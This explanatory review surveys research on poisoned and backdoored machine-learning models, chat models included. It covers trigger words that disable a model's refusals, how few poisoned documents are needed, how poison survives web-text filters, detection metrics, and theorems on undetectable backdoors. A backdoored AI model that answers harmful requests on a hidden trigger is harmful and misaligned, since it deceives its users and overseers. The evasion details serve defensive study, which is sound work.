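# How reliably poisoned AI models can be detected and repaired

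## What a poisoned model is and how defences are scored

Poisoning means tampering with a machine-learning model during its development so that the finished model misbehaves. An attacker may change the training data, the ratings or rewards that steer training, or the weights, which are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. Often the aim is to plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a patch on an image or a style of writing. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Backdoors followed in 2017, with an attack on image classifiers.

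A poisoned chat model might refuse to write a program that breaks into a government database, but start listing the steps when one particular word is added after the same request. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) includes outputs much like these from a backdoored version of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The word is the trigger. The target behaviour is whatever the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present, which here is answering the harmful request. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, likened such a word to "sudo", the command that gives a computer user an administrator's powers, because it makes the model answer any request. They planted the word by poisoning the human feedback that developers use to teach a model which answers are acceptable.

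Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built the same sort of model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on a mix of harmless instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer. The refusals limit the harmful behaviour to prompts that contain the trigger. Without them, the model might become harmful in general, and its owner would notice.

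Whether the backdoor took hold depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The poisoning rate, their share of the training set, mattered much less, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In a separate experiment, the team trained models from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. Those documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so a tiny poisoning rate is not reassuring by itself. However, gibberish is a cruder target than selective compliance, and the team did not test whether those backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows.

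Poisoning does not require a trigger. Early attacks on spam filters used junk mail filled with words from legitimate messages, so that the retrained filter began to block real mail. NIST classifies this as availability poisoning, which lowers the model's overall performance, and notes that the usual performance measures will normally reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance.

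A backdoor gets past ordinary testing because the test set doesn't contain its trigger. The attacker also needs a trigger that rarely turns up by accident. The web page of *TrojAI*, a backdoor-detection programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of an image classifier that sorts soldiers from civilians and labels anyone wearing a certain military patch a civilian. If the patch were common, someone would soon notice the errors. Most research on detection and repair concerns backdoors, and NIST describes that literature as "vast" compared with work on other kinds of poisoning.

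### Where a defender can act, and what to ask

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes four stages at which a defender can intervene. Before training, the defender can search the data and remove suspicious examples. During training, a modified procedure can limit what the model learns from the bad examples that remain. After training, the defender can examine or repair the finished weights. Once the model is in use, a filter can check its inputs and outputs.

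Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods work after training, a category in which they include filters on a running model. Another 33% work during training, and methods that act before training, together with hybrids, make up less than 5%. They criticise researchers for neglecting the stages at which a defender could still keep the backdoor out. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help a company that downloads a finished model, because that company had no part in training and may never see the training data.

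Defences involve detection and removal. Detection helps the defender decide whether to trust a model, while removal is meant to make a compromised model safe to use. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, explains that both can go wrong. A detector can miss a backdoor. A repair reduces the model's ordinary performance somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean to begin with.

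"Detection" also covers several questions. Someone cleaning the chat model's training data wants to know whether a given question-and-answer pair is poisoned. Someone deciding whether to install the finished model wants to know whether the model as a whole is poisoned. The operator of a live service wants to know whether an incoming message contains a trigger, and an investigator may want to know the secret word.

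Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest built on five chat models, each with a secret string that switched off its refusals. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, and their task was to find the strings. For one model, a contestant recovered the planted string exactly. Another team, working on the same model, found a string that drew out even more harmful answers and shared no tokens (the word pieces in which a language model reads text) with the planted one. A poisoned model can therefore have more than one working trigger, and the attacker may know only one of them.

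A method can be useful even if it recovers only part of the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, and ranks every token by how unusually the fine-tuning changed the model's handling of it. In the worked example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:" and the top-ranked token out of 49,152 is "ledger". An auditor could then try likely completions of the phrase and see whether the model misbehaves.

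### The measures

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. If the chat model complies with 190 of 200 harmful requests that carry the secret word, its ASR is 95%. Clean accuracy measures behaviour without the trigger, but papers define it differently. Khilar uses the share of plain questions that the model answers correctly, which was about 0.88 in those experiments. Souly and colleagues use the share of untriggered outputs in which the target behaviour stays absent. A model could score perfectly on this second measure and be useless at everything else, so they also ran standard capability tests. They also report near-trigger accuracy, which checks that a similar-looking but wrong trigger does not set off the backdoor.

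A defence can always lower the attack success rate (ASR) by damaging the model, since a model that outputs nonsense can't give hacking instructions. Yet Abad and colleagues found that roughly 65% of defence papers at AI conferences report ASR, while only 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares are roughly 80% and 39%. When they re-ran published defences on ImageNet-1K, a large photograph dataset, several left clean accuracy close to zero.

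TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called Fidelity, which multiplies the two concerns together:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, it has removed 0.8 of the ASR and kept 0.9 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Despite this fairly high score, a chat model repaired this way would still answer one triggered request in five.

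Detectors are scored by two other measures. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. The same measures work for detectors that check training examples or live inputs. Most detectors produce a score, so both rates depend on how high the score must be before the defender flags something. The table uses invented counts for a company that checks 1,010 models, ten of them backdoored. In each row, the three columns on the right show what happens if the company flags every model in that row and the rows above it.

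| Detector's score | Backdoored models | Clean models | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 10 | 60% | 1% | 6 of 16 |
| High | 3 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 9 of 109 |
| Middle | 1 | 200 | 100% | 30% | 10 of 310 |
| Low | 0 | 700 | 100% | 100% | 10 of 1,010 |

ROC-AUC summarises how well the scores separate backdoored cases from clean ones, without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It also equals the probability that a random backdoored case scores above a random clean one, which is the easier interpretation and the one *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) uses. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

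The 10 backdoored and 1,000 clean models in the table form 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 pairs with one of each. Each of the six backdoored models with very high scores scores higher than 990 clean models and ties with 10. A tie counts as half, so each of the six adds 995 to the total. Each of the three in the "High" row adds 945, and the one in the "Middle" row adds 800. The total is 5,970 + 2,835 + 800 = 9,605 out of 10,000, or a ROC-AUC of 0.96.

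This detector would be hard to use in practice, even though its score of 0.96 would look excellent on a leaderboard. To catch nine of the ten backdoored models, the company has to set the threshold at "High", which flags 109 models. Of these, 100 are clean, so about eleven flags in twelve are false. If each one means a week of investigation or throwing away an expensive model, nobody will run the detector for long. Raising the threshold to "Very high" reduces the false alarms to ten but misses four backdoored models. Accuracy would be an even worse guide than the 0.96 score, because a detector that never flags anything is right about 1,000 of the 1,010 models, or 99%.

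ROC-AUC ignores how rare backdoors are. If the backdoored column were multiplied by 100, so that there were as many backdoored models as clean ones, ROC-AUC would stay at 0.96, and the detection and false positive rates would stay the same too. But at the "High" threshold 900 of 1,000 flags would now be correct, and the same detector would look usable. Statisticians disagree about whether ignoring rarity is a virtue. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* argues that it is, while *Precrec*, which presents a software tool for such curves, warns that the plots can mislead when one class is scarce. Ignoring rarity helps when comparing two detectors, but it hides the share of flags that are correct, which matters most when deciding whether to install one. About half of the models that TrojAI's testers built contained backdoors, and the share among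 models that people download is presumably far lower.

TrojAI still had a sensible reason to adopt ROC-AUC. Its first metric, cross-entropy, heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were often right about whether a model was poisoned but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and teams spent a lot of effort adjusting those probabilities to improve their scores. ROC-AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how a detector ranks models, but it doesn't show a buyer where to set the threshold.

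The acceptable false positive rate depends on what the detector is screening. *TED-LaST* (2025), which screens individual inputs, sets its threshold for a rate of 5% and describes that as acceptable in practice. At that rate, a chat service with a million ordinary messages a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

A published result may also rely on a threshold that no user could have chosen. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) sets each method's threshold to maximise its accuracy on the models being evaluated, which requires knowing which of them are backdoored. The paper also tests thresholds set from clean models alone, which is much closer to what a buyer could do.

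Even a good threshold can fail on clean models trained with a different recipe from the reference models. In Khilar's experiments, a detection statistic wrongly flagged two of six such models. Rescaling the weight changes reduced this to none of six, and the statistic still detected every backdoor. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still flag none of six about 12% of the time.

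Reese and colleagues write in their January 2026 report that false positives were "a major issue" throughout TrojAI too, partly because a badly trained model that keeps making the same mistake can look like a backdoored one. They also found that techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models, and that moving to a new domain took the teams significant work even when the general idea carried over. Removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem. The methods the programme tried can reduce the threat, but the defender still can't be certain that a model is clean. An owner of the chat model could find the secret word, train away the response to it, and still not know whether some other string triggers the same response.

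## Deciding what the defender can see and what counts as a backdoor

Before running any check, a defender has to establish what they can inspect and decide what counts as a backdoor. A laboratory that trains its own chat model can in principle inspect the training data, the weights and the versions it saved during training. A buyer who downloads the finished model gets the weights and little else. A customer who pays to send prompts to someone else's model sees only the answers.

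Even the laboratory that trains a model may not know everything that went into it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note about attackers who want to make an AI system secretly loyal to them, describes a best and a worst case for a company's internal security. In the best case, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another, and audits the finished model. In the worst case, it only does the audit. The author suspects, without giving evidence, that the leading AI companies were in the worst case in January 2026. If that is right, a laboratory's auditors are closer to the buyer's position than they appear, because they can't be sure that the data on file is all the data the model was trained on. An insider could also replace the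 model after it passes the audit.

Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI's organisers pictured the defender as an organisation that outsources a model's development and then has to validate what it receives. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, assumes a similar defender, who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. This defender has no training data, trusted clean model or knowledge of the trigger, and cannot be sure the model has a backdoor. Earlier papers often granted the defender trusted data, a clean reference model or some knowledge of the trigger, which Hughes and colleagues call unrealistic.

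That is too sweeping, because a requirement that rules out one defender may cost another very little.

| What a method may require | Laboratory that trained the model | Buyer with the weights | Customer with outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data | Usually, though the record may be incomplete | Rarely | No |
| Some trusted clean data for the task | Yes | Often | Often, but only for testing |
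| A trusted clean reference model | Sometimes, as an earlier saved version | Only if the suspect model is a fine-tune of a trusted one | At most another model to compare answers with |
| Properties of the trigger | Only after an incident or a tip-off | Only after an incident or a tip-off | Only after an incident or a tip-off |
| The feared behaviour | In part | In part | In part |

A buyer who suspects a fine-tuned version of Llama but trusts Meta's original can realistically use the original as a reference model. Khilar's weight comparison needs both models, so it doesn't help if the original is itself the suspect. A matched clean control is a model trained exactly like the backdoored one but without the poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues trained one for every configuration in their benchmark, which is good experimental practice. A real defender could only make one by knowing which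 examples to leave out, and would then have largely detected the poisoning already.

### How the assumptions compare with practice

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. Most of the questions concern what an outsider can reach, so the survey tests assumptions about attackers better than those about defenders. It does support the buyer's scenario, since 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune models from third parties and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models.

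Researchers' assumptions about data match practice less well. Grosse and colleagues took 32 backdoor papers from an earlier review and found that in 20 of them the attacker alters between 10% and 30% of the training data. Yet 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders have no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data is public. An attacker could still tamper with a public source before the company collects from it. But respondents tended to take either very little or a great deal of their data from public sources, and fewer than 11% had a public share in the 10–30% range that researchers study most. The share an attacker could alter this way is smaller still, since no attacker controls all the public data a company uses.

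This criticism has weakened somewhat since 2023. Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents makes a ceiling of a few per cent on the poisoned share of the data much less reassuring. The share also stops mattering when the attacker trains and publishes the model. Most of the ToxScreen models have a poisoning rate of 10%, which would be unrealistic for someone planting pages on the web but is easy for someone who fine-tunes a model and uploads it.

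Encouragingly for defenders, only 18% of the survey's respondents said that more than half of their data, or an unknown amount, came from public sources. Grosse and colleagues infer that a defence that relies on mostly clean data could be practical, although they worry about the quality of that data. We can learn little from the survey about customers who see only a model's outputs, because the researchers did not send it to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT.

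### Whether the defender must know what to fear

Hughes and colleagues do tell their defender which behaviour to look for. In a post that accompanies the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that without this knowledge nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor, one that preserves the model's abilities and its ordinary good behaviour. They give two reasons. First, a language model already has a nearly endless number of conditional behaviours. For example, it answers in Spanish if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and the mechanism is much like a backdoor's. A search for arbitrary backdoors would therefore produce an overwhelming number of false positives. Second, a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for won't see it.

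The second reason is weaker than the first. A backdoor has to be somewhere in the weights, even if it leaves no trace in the model's ordinary answers, and some scanners examine the weights without needing a description of the behaviour. TrojAI's teams built detectors that look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. Khilar's ranking of tokens doesn't require knowing the target behaviour either. Hughes and colleagues' own models often did leave traces, since many became easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) with all sorts of strings.

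These scanners do without one kind of knowledge but require another. Khilar's scanner requires the original model. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI's weight detectors worked best on small models, when the team had a reference set of other models to learn from, and were much less effective on large ones. After such a scanner raises a flag, someone still has to decide whether the odd behaviour is malicious, so the first reason applies again.

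A defender should list the behaviours they fear, without treating the list as complete. One of the ToxScreen backdoors makes a model write negatively about a particular famous person whenever that person comes up, with no special trigger word in the prompt. An auditor who tests only whether the model refuses harmful requests would miss this backdoor.

### Planted and natural triggers

"Respond Spanish:" also shows why a backdoor is hard to define. A behaviour that appears only when some feature is present could be a backdoor, a useful instruction or an unwanted pattern the model learned from its data. It is a backdoor if somebody planted it, but the weights contain no record of anyone's intentions.

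In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels alone, since the pictures still showed cats. A classifier trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Someone inspecting the altered photographs would have found correctly labelled cats wearing hats. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that adding antlers also makes a classifier more likely to answer "deer".

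From the data alone, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, nobody can tell a planted association between cats and hats from a natural one. Every defence therefore has to assume something about the attack or about the clean data, and each assumption gives an attacker something to violate:

- Many defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal representations. An attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in.
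- Defences that assume a small or simple trigger miss the hat.
- A defence may assume that poisoned examples do nothing to help the model on clean inputs, which can fail if the attacker's examples carry correct labels.
- Methods that guarantee protection against a limited number of poisoned examples assume that the model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

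Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a given feature, let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output (such as its confidence in the label) on examples with that feature when the training set contains *k* other examples with it. The feature's strength is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the effect of adding one more such example. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted feature first.

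That is sensible for someone who wants a robust model, but less satisfying for someone investigating sabotage, who cares how the feature got there. The argument also applies only to what the data itself contains. A laboratory that records where each photograph came from might notice that a single contributor supplied all the photographs with hats.

A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a model learned from ordinary data, without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that cleanly trained image models, including one downloaded from a public source, contain natural counterparts of planted backdoors. It compares these to vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Natural trojans are likely to cause false positives in a detector.

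TrojAI's evaluators looked for this effect. In nine of the first twelve rounds, which covered image and text models, 4% to 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as poisoned by at least half of the teams. These models had often been through heavier adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. This is a problem because the testers wanted robust models so that planted triggers would stand out. In one round, half of the wrongly flagged models had been trained on the same one of eleven datasets, a set of grocery reviews. These are only correlations, and many models with the same settings did not draw these false alarms.

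The evaluators then tested traffic-sign classifiers directly for natural triggers. For both clean and backdoored models, they searched for the patch that would cause the most consistent misclassification. Large patches worked on nearly every model, but patches with the size and position of the planted triggers did much worse. Excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of these worked on more than 80% of images, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" and that natural ones did not distort the programme's scores.

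The conclusion seems fair for that round, but only one of its 108 clean models was mistaken for poisoned by half the teams, so the experiment can't explain the false alarms in rounds where they were common. Natural triggers can also take forms other than patches. When the evaluators trained a classifier on satellite photographs, its error rate on military facilities was sharply different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. They also imagine an army that builds a football pitch on its base because the model associates pitches with schools.

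There is much less evidence for large language models. Reese and colleagues call natural trojans more elusive than planted ones, but their experiments measured only planted triggers. In one experiment, which used five prompts for each word, two poisoned versions of Google's Gemma-2 gave more weight to their own trigger words than a clean version did. Nobody in the programme measured how often an ordinary chat model has a natural weakness strong enough to set off a detector.

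A defender can avoid part of the problem of defining a backdoor by deciding what they need to know. If they only need to know whether the model is safe to run, they can treat a harmful natural trigger exactly like a planted one, but finding out whether a supplier cheated requires evidence about the model's history.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

Even with a clear definition, a defender may face a backdoor that no feasible amount of computation can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

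In their definition, honest training produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. Dishonest training produces a classifier *h̃* and a key. Anyone with the key can change an input *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

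The theorem shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier that a defender who sees only outputs can't feasibly detect. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already depends on them. They are enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker alongside the original classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a signature on the rest, and if the signature is valid, it replaces the classifier's output with one the attacker chose. The defender would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, and seeing other people's triggered inputs wouldn't help them make a new one.

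With the weights in hand, a defender still couldn't find an input that sets off this backdoor, but might well notice the checker. To hide a backdoor from full inspection, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a much narrower class of models, based on random Fourier features. These have one hidden layer, whose weights *g*ᵢ and offsets *b*ᵢ are random numbers that training never changes:

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

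Only the output weights *w*ᵢ are learned. The attacker trains them honestly on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers. The rigged numbers contain a hidden regularity, so adding the key to *x* shifts every cosine in the sum by about half a turn. This changes the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum, which flips the answer. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from genuine ones would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature one, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

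The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Its security depends on how hard it is to find a faint planted pattern in random data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

Neither full-access proof covers a modern chat model, which has many layers, all adjusted over a long training run. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether these hidden backdoors would survive further training. They also prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that ordinary training steps leave it unchanged, which allows the signature backdoor to survive. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture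 behind chat models. It is meant to stop a defender who has the weights from eliciting the behaviour, which is a weaker property than hiding that a backdoor exists.

### Attackers who can only add data

All of these attackers control the weights or the random numbers used in training. The theorems don't show that someone who can only add examples to a training set could do anything similar. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical defences detect its traces, but they didn't prove this.

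Kaneko proves a related limit, treating a backdoor as a rule that decides which inputs count as triggered and assuming that the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Training can then install the rule only by learning it from those examples, so poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. If training does install the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure.

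To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four open language models on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the poisoned models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results and kept the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The poisoned models largely memorised their training examples, but on new lists neither they nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

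The result helps an investigator who has logs full of triggered inputs after an attack, but it does little for a buyer who has never seen a triggered input. It concerns reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key, instead of only choosing their labels.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

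If detection can be impossible, a defender might try to make the backdoor harmless without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested making several copies of each input, adding different random noise to each copy, and averaging the model's answers. This protects against any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. However, more noise makes the answers worse, and an attacker who knows how much noise is added can choose a trigger that changes the input more.

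*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) took the idea further, with methods that provably weaken or remove some backdoors even if no one can detect them. The methods need only the model's outputs, so in principle even the customer with the least access could use them. They rely on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random other inputs. For example, if the correct answer *f* is a linear function, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. The defender picks *r* at random, runs the model on *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second output from the first. The model never receives *x* itself, which may contain the trigger. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, the result is nearly always correct.

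The guarantee comes from the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control, so it holds however cleverly the attacker built the model. But the defender has to know that structure, such as that the correct answers follow a linear function. The right reply to a chat message has no obvious structure of this kind, and adding random noise to a question usually produces a different question.

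## Screening the training data

A laboratory that holds its own training data can search it for poison before training a model. A buyer with only the weights can't, although investigators can sometimes recover memorised examples from a finished model. Screening costs little compared with a training run, and a model can't learn a backdoor from examples that were removed before training. But like other defences, each filter depends on an assumption about the poison, in this case about how it differs from clean data.

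### Filters on content

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a trusted reference set, then removes examples containing words that are suspiciously common. It works when the poisoned examples keep repeating the same words. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a published backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. A better-informed version caught no poisoned examples in a dataset about Israeli dishes, which came from research into how harmless-looking examples can change a model's wider behaviour.

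Other filters use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish scores far higher than ordinary prose, and a nonsense word raises the score of the sentence it appears in. These filters depend on the poison being unnatural, so they are unlikely to flag a fluent paragraph that recommends one make of car over another.

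Companies that train on web text already filter it, mainly to remove junk. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poison would survive this filtering if an attacker posted it in the comments on other people's web pages. They worked on saved copies of pages rather than live sites, and used the filters from Dolma 3, an open collection of training text.

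Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. When the team replaced those comments with poison, 71.9% of the replacements survived the step that turns a web page into plain text. Rules about length, repetition and similar features then kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying the five figures gives 0.13%, the chance that poison aimed at a random page ends up in the training set.

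The poison did not cause most of these losses. About 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed the last three filters, compared with 5.5% of poisoned pages. The filters score each page as a whole, so a comment of about 40 words hardly changes the score of a good article.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of pages is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The 0.13% figure is an upper limit, because an attacker would have to post on every page that has comments, including those with spam protection the researchers couldn't see. Other companies' filters may let through more or less than Dolma 3's.

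Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed the signal from unnatural poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted opinions survived. To test whether such opinions affect a model, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on text that favoured, for example, Citroën over Renault. The largest clean model preferred the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, this rose to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, it fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning. It is encouraging that the larger models lost more of the effect than the smaller ones, but even the larger models were tiny by current standards.

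### How few documents are enough

Letting even a little poison through is risky because an attack can succeed without a substantial share of the training data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, with three runs for each number.

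To check for gibberish, the researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. For the largest model it is 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. The attack worked just as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

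A defender who ignores any pattern that makes up less than 0.1% of the data would therefore miss this attack. In the largest dataset, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, around 600 times the amount of poison. As the dataset grows, the same threshold lets the defender ignore more tokens, even though the attacker needs no more poison.

Lowering the threshold, however, makes the filter flag more clean documents. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset would hold about 155 million of them, and a filter with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 1.5 million along with the 250 poisoned ones. A company could delete all the flagged documents unread and lose only about 1% of its data, but there would be too many to investigate.

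The success of a filter that only deletes documents depends on how many poisoned ones get past it. Removing 60% of the 250 would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these experiments. But an attacker can add more documents to make up for the filter. If it catches 90%, getting 250 through would take 2,500, which is still only 0.0016% of the largest dataset.

The result held for one other behaviour. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Both behaviours are simple and easy to measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular circumstances, would need more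 examples.

It's also unclear whether the figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to web comments. Graf and colleagues use it to estimate that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages. But Souly and colleagues poisoned the data with whole documents, most of them far longer than a comment, and used the kind of gibberish that rewriting removes. Neither team tested whether 250 poisoned comments would be enough.

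### Outliers in the model's representations

An example that looks normal to a reader may still look unusual inside a network trained on it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, based a filter on this idea. They considered an attacker who adds a mark to pictures of, say, cars and labels them as cats. To classify these pictures as cats, the network has to respond strongly to the mark, and that response separates them from real cats. The method has six steps:

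1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take all the training images with one label. For each image *x*ᵢ, record the activity of a late layer of the network as a list of numbers, *R*(*x*ᵢ).
3. Average these lists to get *R̂*, and subtract the average from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* along which the results vary most. (In mathematical terms, *v* is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred lists.)
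5. Give each image an outlier score, τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̂*) · *v*)², which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and retrain from scratch. If the defender thinks a label has at most 250 poisoned images, the method removes 1.5 times as many, or 375.

Suppose 95 clean images sit near 0 along *v* and five poisoned ones sit near 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean images score about 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90.

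In the experiments, 250 poisoned images, equal to 5% of the training images with the chosen label, were enough to make a network misclassify over 90% of triggered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within 1% of a clean network's. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because ordinary variation between photographs obscured the trigger, so the method needs the network to amplify the trigger first.

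Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the approach works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean and poisoned groups in any direction. The two groups are separable if the distance between their averages, μ_D and μ_W, satisfies

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, and roughly 1,900σ apart at 0.00016%, the share in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset. The method may work with smaller gaps, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the constant is loose, but the guarantee becomes useless when poison is very rare. Web text also has no labels that would divide it into smaller groups with a larger share of poison.

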